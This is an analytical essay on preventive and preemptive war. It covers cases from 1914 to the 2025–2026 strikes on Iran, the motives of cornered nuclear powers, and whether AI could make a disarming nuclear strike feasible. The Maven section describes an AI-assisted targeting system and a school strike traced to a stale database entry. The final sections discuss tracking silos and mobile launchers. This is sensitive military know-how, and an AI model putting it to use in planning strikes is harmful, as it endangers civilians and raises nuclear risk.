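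The temptation to strike first grew stronger in the early 1950s as the United States rearmed. American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and officials who had feared in 1950 that they would lose a war came to believe the United States was temporarily superior. Van Evera, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, shows that policy followed the military balance. The United States did not plan to fight a general war to defend Berlin in 1950 and 1951, but it did from 1952. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wondered, in a message to his secretary of state, whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment.

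He did not start one, and Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction of his own theory, for which he offers several reasons. The United States expected its superiority to decline only to parity, so waiting did not threaten its survival. Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death, which made a later war look less certain. A preventive war would have brought heavy losses, and allies would have opposed it. Moral restraint and military calculation both favored waiting throughout, so the case cannot show which mattered more. The change in policy over Berlin suggests that calculation at least determined how much risk American leaders would take.

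### China's first bomb

China in the early 1960s was a much weaker target, with no nuclear weapons and a collapsing alliance with Moscow. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert raiders, according to the National Security Archive (2001), and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwanese leaders. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a remark by William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, about an "accidental drop", presumably a bombing that Washington and Moscow would pass off as a mistake.

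In 1963 Kennedy had someone sound out the Soviet ambassador on whether Moscow would agree not to interfere, according to the history magazine Origins. Soviet leaders showed no interest. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy wanted a military strike or had nothing definite in mind.

The main argument for waiting came from State Department planners, who concluded in October 1963 that a bomb would be useful to China mainly as a deterrent against an attack on its own territory. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), they thought that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would leave the United States far stronger, and that it would still face border wars and Chinese-backed revolutions much as before. They therefore saw no need to change existing policies. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*,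 the most detailed history of the episode, write that the study had an immediate influence in Washington.

In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misread how the programme worked.

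The United States did not strike China in 1964, even though China could not have hit it back with nuclear weapons. The low risk of retaliation was not reason enough to attack, because American leaders saw little to gain. They expected to live with a nuclear-armed China, much as they had learned to live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. If they had expected China to use the bomb differently, they might have decided to attack, even with the same forces.

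### Fear and confidence in June 1967

On 14 May 1967 Egypt began moving troops into the Sinai. It then expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June. On the first day, by Van Evera's figures, it destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197.

There is good evidence that Israeli leaders feared an attack. On the eve of war, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told the prime minister that Egypt was eager to strike first and that letting it do so would be fatal. Egyptian commanders had planned an attack for late May, but President Nasser cancelled it. Some Egyptian pilots believed they could destroy Israel's air force within hours.

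The evidence that Israeli leaders expected to win is equally good. Dayan predicted that a first strike would destroy at least a hundred Egyptian aircraft, and air force commanders recommended war because they trusted their plan. American intelligence analysts thought Israel could hold off Arab attacks on every front at once. Menachem Begin, a minister in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

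Israeli leaders could have been both sincerely afraid and sincerely confident, and each feeling made the other more dangerous. If they put their loss from striking first (F) at 10 and their loss if Egypt struck first (S) at 60, any chance of an Egyptian attack above one in six was enough to justify a strike. Waiting also hurt Israel, because it had called up reservists and could not keep them away from their jobs for long.

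Israel's timing suggests that its leaders feared an eventual attack more than one within hours. They waited three weeks and spent the last week seeking American approval. Like Mueller and colleagues, Van Evera still counts the war as preemptive, but he cites another scholar, Alexander George, who thinks it falls short of the strict definition. Van Evera also thinks Israel and Egypt would probably have fought even without a first-strike advantage. But with more time, Nasser might have seen that no outside power would rescue him from defeat and backed down.

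### Iran in June 2025

Israel saw both kinds of window when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, and was producing more. Iran was also unusually weak. Israel had damaged Iranian air defences the previous October and had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. Syria's government, which was friendly to Iran, had fallen in December.

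Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, and perhaps within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Israel called the operation preemptive, but it was preventive, because even if Netanyahu was right, he was describing a future capability and not an imminent attack.

Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, its nuclear complex at Isfahan, and its air defences and missile launchers. It also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with the stated aim of destroying Iran's ability to enrich uranium. American bombers dropped fourteen of the country's largest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

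Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about a thousand drones at Israel, killing about thirty people. It responded to the American attack by firing fourteen missiles at an air base in Qatar, but it gave advance notice and killed nobody. About a thousand Iranians had died by the time a ceasefire began on 24 June.

The attackers' confidence about retaliation was largely justified. They were less successful in ending the threat from Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump said the American strikes had obliterated the sites, but an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for the enriched uranium. Eight months later, the same two countries attacked Iran again.

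### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States struck Tehran and other Iranian cities, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening attacks. An attack of that kind can give surviving leaders a reason to fire early. American planners had looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, according to officials quoted in a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to a White House count given in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These included over 2,000 command posts and communication sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

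American leaders have justified the war mainly as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026), Vice President JD Vance argues that a nuclear-armed Iran would use the weapon as leverage or might attack with it. This is an argument for prevention, and Chatham House likewise judges Israel's part in the attack to be preventive.

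Iran could still retaliate after the opening strikes. It launched waves of missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and it restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By June the war had killed thousands and upended energy markets, as Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*.

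Russia and China condemned the attacks in both years, but neither fought for Iran. Russia's partnership treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, does not require it to. China had been buying most of Iran's exported oil, yet Trump took a high-profile delegation to China in November 2026 while the American navy was blockading Iranian ports.

The fighting has slowed but not ended. The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum in mid-June. Under the memorandum, Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Washington had to bargain over the uranium, which suggests that two bombing campaigns had not eliminated it. Attacks resumed within days, and the two governments then agreed to halt them, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks,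 Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August without one.

By early December, US-Iran talks had been deadlocked for months. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes tankers hitting mines in the strait, an American blockade of Iranian ports and American escorts for ships passing through. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), an Iranian naval commander insisted that the strait remained closed, while the foreign minister said Iran was still willing to negotiate on the basis of the June memorandum. JNS cites a CBS report that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive.

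Much of this resembles Van Evera's pattern of a strong attacker that expects too much from its first blow. The war also brought a political penalty, with Vance blaming it for the Republican losses in the November elections. But Trump said afterwards that he had expected oil to reach $300 a barrel and that he would do it again. If that is what he really thought, he overestimated at least the rise in oil prices and attacked anyway. Leaders who regard a rival's nuclear weapon as intolerable may start a war even if they expect it to do serious economic damage.

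### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times its average daily rate over the 38 days. The Maven Smart System helped make this possible. According to the Los Angeles Times, it combines more than 150 data inputs and cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

Since late 2024 Maven had included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to Klare, commanders could ask the system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. It also suggested which unit should attack, then read damage reports and produced a new list. Howard (2026), in *How AI is shaping the war in Iran*, writes that AI-driven data, combined with human intelligence from the CIA and Israel's Mossad, helped enable the precise strike on Khamenei.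 The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Arab News reports at least 168 deaths, and Klare over 170. Some shorter reports mention only the 120 or so children killed, which makes the toll look lower than it was.

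The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven received that entry, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

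Accounts of the cause have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed human error. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation had described a series of failures to Bloomberg. The order for an overwhelming assault had left little time to check targets. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian protection team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Some staff also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, although it is unclear why.

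Howard's summary goes further and says that AI-driven data led to the catastrophe. There is little evidence for that. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school. The false entry was years older than the campaign, and human staff could have copied it too. Maven let officers turn more entries into targets each day, at a time when fewer people were checking them.

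The Pentagon says only that the strike is under investigation, and it had not released its findings as of late November, according to Newsweek. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools helped staff sort data quickly but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body and said only Iran had committed war crimes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

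Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (a reply also reported in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature has already caught some. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab.

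### From Iran to a nuclear equal

Israel could tolerate Iran's retaliation in June 2025 because the warheads were conventional. A few dozen missiles landed in built-up areas and killed about thirty people. The same number of nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country. A first strike that prevents nine-tenths of the enemy's retaliation can therefore succeed against Iran but be catastrophic if the enemy is Russia, China or the United States.

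The attackers of 2026 also had time to strike repeatedly. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day, less than a tenth of the total they hit in 38 days. Maven's ability to process damage reports and draw up new target lists was useful because aircraft could return. A nuclear rival could fire its surviving missiles within minutes or hours, so an attacker would have to get almost everything right in the first wave.

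Different errors would matter in a disarming strike, too. At Minab, an out-of-date record put a school on the target list. A disarming strike fails when the list leaves something out, such as a launcher that moved the night before or a submarine that nobody found. The public record of the Iran campaign covers much more of what American forces hit by mistake than of what they missed. Iran's continued missile fire shows that they missed a good deal, even though they had already broken the country's defences and controlled its airspace.

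Neither war showed how a great power responds when it is attacked. Russia and China could stay out because the attacks did not threaten their survival. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to make its attackers stop, so the wars give little guidance on whether a nuclear power losing its forces would hold its fire.

The political lessons carry over better. In both years, governments attacked without an imminent threat because they feared a future capability and thought they could bear the retaliation. Iran then did serious harm without matching its enemies' weapons, by closing a shipping lane. A great power would have many more ways to do this, including some that no planner had anticipated.

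Leaders who defeat a weaker enemy can also misjudge a stronger one. After Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, Hitler told his officers that a campaign against the Soviet Union would be a child's game by comparison. Leaders could make a similar mistake after a quick first day of strikes on Tehran if they focus on how many targets their forces hit and overlook how little Iran could do to stop them.

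## When would a cornered power strike first?

A government can attack without expecting to win if it thinks that waiting or giving in would be worse. Four separate motives can lead it to do so, and a measure that weakens one may not affect the others.

### Four motives

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the incentive to fire weapons that an enemy would otherwise probably destroy. Suppose Norland has 100 missiles in the open and expects an Estmark attack to destroy 90. It can fire all 100 now or only ten after the attack. This pressure makes a first strike more likely when weapons are exposed and an attack seems close, and it should fade if Norland hides its missiles. Firing all 100 at Estmark's cities would only bring on the retaliation Norland fears, so the pressure is greatest when an early launch could destroy Estmark's weapons or halt an invasion.

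Decapitation is an attack on the leaders who would order retaliation and the links that would carry their orders. Even if hiding Norland's missiles saved all of them, they would be useless if nobody was left to order a launch. Leaders who fear this have reason to give others launch authority in advance, or to strike at the first sign that an enemy is hunting them. Protecting a successor who could give the order helps reduce this danger.

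A power with a now-or-never motive believes that waiting means certain defeat, which is an extreme form of the fear behind preventive war. It would time its attack according to whatever is weakening its position, such as a rival's arms programme or a shrinking stock of fuel.

A leader may also gamble for personal survival. Suppose Norland would lose 30 by conceding and 70 on average by fighting. If its president expects a mob to kill him for conceding but has a one-in-four chance of surviving a war, he is still personally better off fighting. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argues that this danger depends on the type of government. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their office, and harsh dictators can often suppress the anger that follows a modest defeat. Leaders of partly repressive regimes risk exile, prison or death after even a modest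 defeat, so a disastrous one would hardly be worse for them. Goemans predicts that they will fight on and choose risky methods that might bring a large success. His book is mainly about why wars continue. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), he and Giacomo Chiozza extend the argument to how wars begin, and find that leaders who fear being removed from office by force are more likely to start conflicts.

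Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to take risks to avoid a loss. That tendency could strengthen any of these motives. In one of their experiments, people chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had the larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92 per cent took it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

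The sums were hypothetical, and heads of government decide with advisers and much more at stake. A leader's reference point is also hard to know. A leader may be more likely to gamble to recover a lost province if he still counts it as his own than if he has accepted the loss. Anyone who works out the reference point after the war has begun can make the theory fit almost any decision.

### Germany in July 1914

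German leaders in 1914 had a strong now-or-never motive. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish around 1917 and building railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its forces. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war before Russia finished arming.

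After a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium three days later.

Something like use-it-or-lose-it pressure appeared in the last days of the crisis. The German plan required troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost at once, and each day of Russian preparation used up part of Germany's head start. Waiting could have ruined the plan, but the German army was in no danger of sudden destruction. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg held back German mobilisation until Russia had announced its own, so that the German public and Britain would see Russia as the aggressor. That delay is hard to explain if fear of an imminent Russian attack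 was driving him, but it fits Fearon's finding that going first became a military concern only late in the crisis.

Fear of decapitation played no part, and the evidence that German leaders went to war to save themselves is weak. Goemans's argument fits Germany better later in the war. In January 1917, German leaders chose to sink merchant ships without warning, even though they expected this to bring the United States into the war. The navy had promised that Britain would seek peace within months. Britain fought on, and the United States declared war in April.

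Germany was cornered only if Moltke's forecast about Russia was right, and nobody could test that forecast because the war wrecked the Russian army before the programme was complete.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's deadline was easier to identify. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and within days the freeze had become an oil embargo, which Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined. Japan had been getting about four-fifths of its oil from the United States.

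On 31 July the chief of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that the oil would last about two years in peace and eighteen months in war, so Japan should strike soon. Hirohito asked whether he expected a victory like the destruction of the Russian fleet in 1905. Nagano replied that he was not sure Japan would win at all.

On 5 November Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, gave an imperial conference the oil estimates below, in millions of kilolitres. They start from a stock of 8.4 million, including 1.5 million that planners set aside as a reserve, and assume that Japan captures the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

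| Year of war | Usable stock at start | New supply | Consumption | Usable stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.90 | 0.85 | 5.20 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

Even on these figures, war would bring Japan within 150,000 kilolitres of having only its oil reserve left, and a 6 per cent shortfall in the second year's supply would have used up that margin. Naval planners also expected the Japanese fleet to shrink relative to the American one, from about 70 per cent of its size in late 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, as new American ships entered service.

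Japan had no plan to conquer the United States. Its leaders hoped to seize the oil, hold a ring of islands, and wait for German victories and American weariness to produce a negotiated peace. To see why doubt about winning did not stop them, let C be the loss from conceding, L the loss from defeat, and W the loss from a war that ends in a settlement. Fighting is the smaller expected loss when the chance of a settlement is greater than

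(L − C)/(L − W)

If a government rates the harm from losing a war at 100, from winning one at 10 and from conceding at 40, it should fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above two in three. If it rates the harm from conceding at 90, any chance above one in nine is enough.

Japanese leaders put C very high. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting for four years. The prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told the conference that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it sat tight. He also objected that withdrawing would waste the sacrifices of the war in China. Under prospect theory, the explanation would be that he counted conquered territory as Japan's own, so giving it up felt like a loss. Japan later grew rich without its empire, which suggests that its leaders overestimated the cost of conceding at least as badly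 as they overestimated their chances in war.

Japan's leaders also had personal reasons to fear backing down, since army officers had murdered several politicians in the 1930s. Hirohito said in 1946 that there would have been a coup if he had vetoed the war. He had a motive to say this, because the Allies had recently been considering whether to put him on trial, but the fear was reasonable.

### China in Korea, 1950

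China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American-led forces crossed in October 1950, and Chinese troops began entering Korea in strength on 19 October. Mao attacked even though the United States had about 300 atomic bombs it could have used on Chinese cities and China had none to retaliate with.

Mao and his premier, Zhou Enlai, worried that American troops on the border would threaten China's industrial north-east. China would have to keep a large army there for years without knowing when an attack might come. They thought that if China had to fight, it should do so in the Korean mountains while North Korea still had an army. Their motive was closer to fear that waiting would leave China worse off than to fear of an attack within days, and Washington had no plan to invade China. The historian Chen Jian argues in *China's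 Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao also wanted to promote revolution in Asia and mobilise the Chinese public. If he is right, China might have entered the war even if its border had been safe.

Mao paused the deployment for several days in mid-October when Stalin declined to provide immediate air cover over Korea, but then went ahead without it.

### Why so few wars are preemptive

Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* examined interstate wars since 1816. Reiter classed a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the Six-Day War. All three are debatable, because German and Chinese leaders feared the longer-term future at least as much as an imminent attack, and Israeli leaders were very confident in their plan as well as afraid.

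Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, used a different rule and got a much larger number. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, and he took each state's attitude from databases of 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997. Between 19 and 33 per cent of the wars qualified, depending on the coding, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The databases don't show how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so Lindley could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Reiter's three preemptive cases would be about 4 per cent of the same list, which would leave most of the 23 as preventive.

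The states that started these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked. States that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their victims. Lindley thinks the first group's weakness implies some desperation. That is reasonable, but a weak state may also attack because it has found a good plan or expects help from allies, and the power scores don't measure either. They measure things like population, steel and soldiers.

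Preemption is rare partly because governments seldom know that an attack is coming. Antagonists can rarely tell whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive, according to a Carnegie Council essay. Even when a government is fairly sure, the advantage of going first rarely outweighs the losses from war, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* notes. Reiter also stresses the political damage of firing first, which persuaded Israel to wait in October 1973.

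The small number of preemptive wars is reassuring about conventional crises, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear ones. It gives the share of wars that were preemptive, whereas the risk in a crisis depends on how many crises ended without war. A clean record doesn't prove that the risk is low, either. Suppose nuclear powers have faced one another in thirty serious crises and none has launched a preemptive nuclear strike. If the true risk were 9.5 per cent in each crisis, they would still get through all thirty about one time in twenty. The record therefore makes a risk of one in two very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one close to one in ten. It is also weak evidence about a future in which weapons are easier to find and destroy.

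### North Korea

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 covers most of the reasons a cornered power might strike first. It sets out five conditions for nuclear use, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*. Three involve an attack that has happened or is imminent: an attack with weapons of mass destruction, an attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, and a lethal attack on important strategic targets. An attack on strategic targets need only be "judged to be on the horizon", as Davenport (2022) quotes the text in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The fourth condition is a need to seize the initiative in a war and stop it from expanding, and the fifth is a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence.

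These conditions respond to South Korean plans. One, called Kill Chain, would destroy North Korean missile launchers before they fire, which puts pressure on North Korea to use its missiles before it loses them. Another would attack the North Korean leadership. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* interprets the clause on automatic retaliation, which applies if an attack endangers the command system, as an attempt to deter an attack on the leadership.

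Analysts disagree about how much the law changed. CSIS calls it a marked departure from the 2013 law, whose language was about deterring and retaliating against nuclear states. Davenport thinks the central tenets have stayed the same since 2013, and doubts that a law passed by a largely symbolic legislature would restrain Kim Jong Un if he wanted to ignore it.

North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority" to the state nuclear command organisation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says this probably formalises existing wartime plans. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says control may be loosening, because mobile launchers in remote areas may lose contact with the capital. If Kim trusts others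 to retaliate after his death, he has less reason to fire at the first rumour of an attack on him, but delegating authority would also allow more people to start a nuclear war.

In *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, Sinkewicz (2026) repeated a newspaper report that the constitution now requires a nuclear strike if an enemy assassinates Kim, and linked the change to the killing of Khamenei. The constitution's article on nuclear command contains no such requirement. The automatic-strike clause dates from the 2022 law, more than three years before Khamenei died.

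### Russia

The 2024 doctrine of the Russian Federation (2024) also lists five conditions that could lead to nuclear use. They are:

- reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies
- the use of weapons of mass destruction against them, or against Russian forces abroad
- an attack on sites whose disruption would undermine Russia's nuclear response
- conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus
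- reliable information that a mass of aircraft, missiles or drones has taken off and crossed the Russian border.

The condition on conventional aggression covers a war that Russia is losing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the previous doctrine, from 2020, required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", so the new wording sets a lower threshold for nuclear use. The condition on disrupted sites reflects the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. But every condition describes an attack that is already under way, so Russia could be the first to use nuclear weapons under this text without striking preemptively.

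In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, interpreted the country's nuclear doctrine more broadly than its wording. He wrote that it in effect provides for a preemptive nuclear strike if the state's existence is at risk or the country has sustained unacceptable damage, according to TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia’s preemptive nuclear strike*, though a strike after such damage would be retaliation. In the same article, Medvedev acknowledged that the doctrine "does not directly provide for" preemptive use and that the war in Ukraine has created no immediate need for nuclear weapons, according to London Business News' *‘Russia considers launching a nuclear strike’ as Medvedev delivers chilling message*.

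The doctrine reserves the decision for the president, not Medvedev. Four days before Medvedev's article appeared, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on nuclear risks and restated that a nuclear war must never be fought, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported. Russia's conduct has also been more cautious than its threats. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed long-range bombers at several Russian bases, which arguably met the condition on disrupted sites, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

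### Pakistan

Pakistan fears losing a conventional war to India, its much larger neighbour. According to The Week (2026), it refuses to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and its policy of "full spectrum deterrence" leaves it free to use them early in a war to offset India's conventional superiority. The weapon most closely tied to this policy is the Nasr, a missile with a 70-kilometre range that could hit an invading army near the border.

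In May 2025 India struck deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan replied with conventional weapons. *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) concludes that fear of escalation did not hold India back, and that conventional forces are replacing nuclear ones at the top of Pakistan's strategy. According to Dawn, Khalid Kidwai, an adviser to Pakistan's nuclear command, said the nuclear arsenal still keeps Indian plans in check. Both views could be partly right, since nuclear weapons may have limited the conflict even though they did not prevent it.

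Pakistan has since created an Army Rocket Force Command, which Kidwai says will raise the nuclear threshold. The scholar Rabia Akhtar, quoted in Dawn's *Reimagining deterrence, 28 years after Chagai*, thinks the new force could give leaders more conventional options before they reach that threshold. A constitutional amendment also created a commander who oversees the nuclear command and reports through the army, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. More conventional missiles may delay the point at which Pakistan feels cornered, but they don't change what its doctrine allows if India breaks through.

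### When cornered states yield or wait

Wohlstetter feared that revolt in the Soviet satellite states might push Moscow into a surprise attack. When the revolts came in 1989, the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but it let its European allies go and then dissolved without attacking anyone. Its leaders had no reason to expect an invasion, and Mikhail Gorbachev could expect to survive his fall from power.

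Other governments have yielded under heavier pressure. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962 in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Japan had attacked in 1941 to avoid retreating from China, but it surrendered in 1945 with a large army still at home, and Hirohito kept his throne. In late 1950 the United States suffered a humiliating retreat in Korea but did not use its atomic bombs.

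In most of these cases, leaders had a way out they could accept, as Goemans's argument would predict. The cases are only examples, so they cannot show how often cornered states yield. No leader with nuclear weapons has yet faced a foreign army about to overthrow him, so the worst case has no precedent. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, who lost power and then their lives after foreign attacks, had no nuclear weapons.

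### Emotion and loss of control

A leader might also strike in anger or panic. Pauly and McDermott discuss this possibility in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Brinkmanship means pressuring an opponent by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. Schelling compared it to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can dance near the edge until the other gives in.

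In Schelling's version, the danger comes from events that leaders don't control. Powell objected that if both sides have secure forces and keep control of them, a deliberate step into nuclear war would be irrational, leaving no element of chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can keep control of their weapons and still make an irrational choice. Pauly and McDermott trace the risk to three sources: accidents that leaders overreact to, failures of self-control after a humiliation or provocation, and acts by subordinates or others that an enemy may misread as deliberate.

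During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither event led to war, because Kennedy and Khrushchev still had to decide how to respond, and both held back.

Fear may therefore make one leader concede and another attack, and Pauly and McDermott stress that people differ greatly in how well they control such reactions. Their account explains why a threat can frighten an opponent even when carrying it out would be suicidal. It is less useful for predicting what a particular leader will do, because an enemy can't measure his self-control before pressuring him.

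## Can AI make a disarming strike on nuclear forces work?

A leader considering a first strike, whether from confidence or desperation, has to estimate how many of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive it. Between great powers, the prudent estimate since the late 1950s has been that too many would survive. AI could change that estimate by helping an attacker find hidden weapons and by making the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a disarming strike much cheaper to build.

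A disarming strike was becoming more likely to succeed even before the recent advances in AI. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them against blast, concealing them and owning many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors have made concealment less effective, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and stop shrinking its arsenal.

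### Silos

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds a missile ready to fire. Satellites can photograph silos, so an attacker knows where they are and mainly needs accuracy. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their own article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. If misses are independent, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017.

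This gain came from better missile guidance and from submarines fixing their own position more exactly, and AI had little to do with it. A silo's remaining protection is that its missile can be launched before the attacking warhead lands. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply. A state that doubts it could launch on warning in time has to rely on weapons the attacker can't find.

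### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. In peacetime, most of these trucks sit in garrisons at known locations. On high alert, they scatter onto roads and into shelters, where they are much harder to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Attackers now have radar satellites that work at night and through cloud, along with drones and ground sensors that can detect the sound of a passing truck.

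These sensors produce far more data than people can examine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how software could combine the data quickly enough to follow mobile launchers almost in real time. He doubts this would be enough for a successful strike. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved.

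If a mobile launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the warhead arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 300 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the attacker would still need to track the launcher until impact and steer the warhead as it descends. Tunnels interrupt the tracking, and a launcher that enters a tunnel with three exits may leave by any of them or stay inside.

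### Submarines

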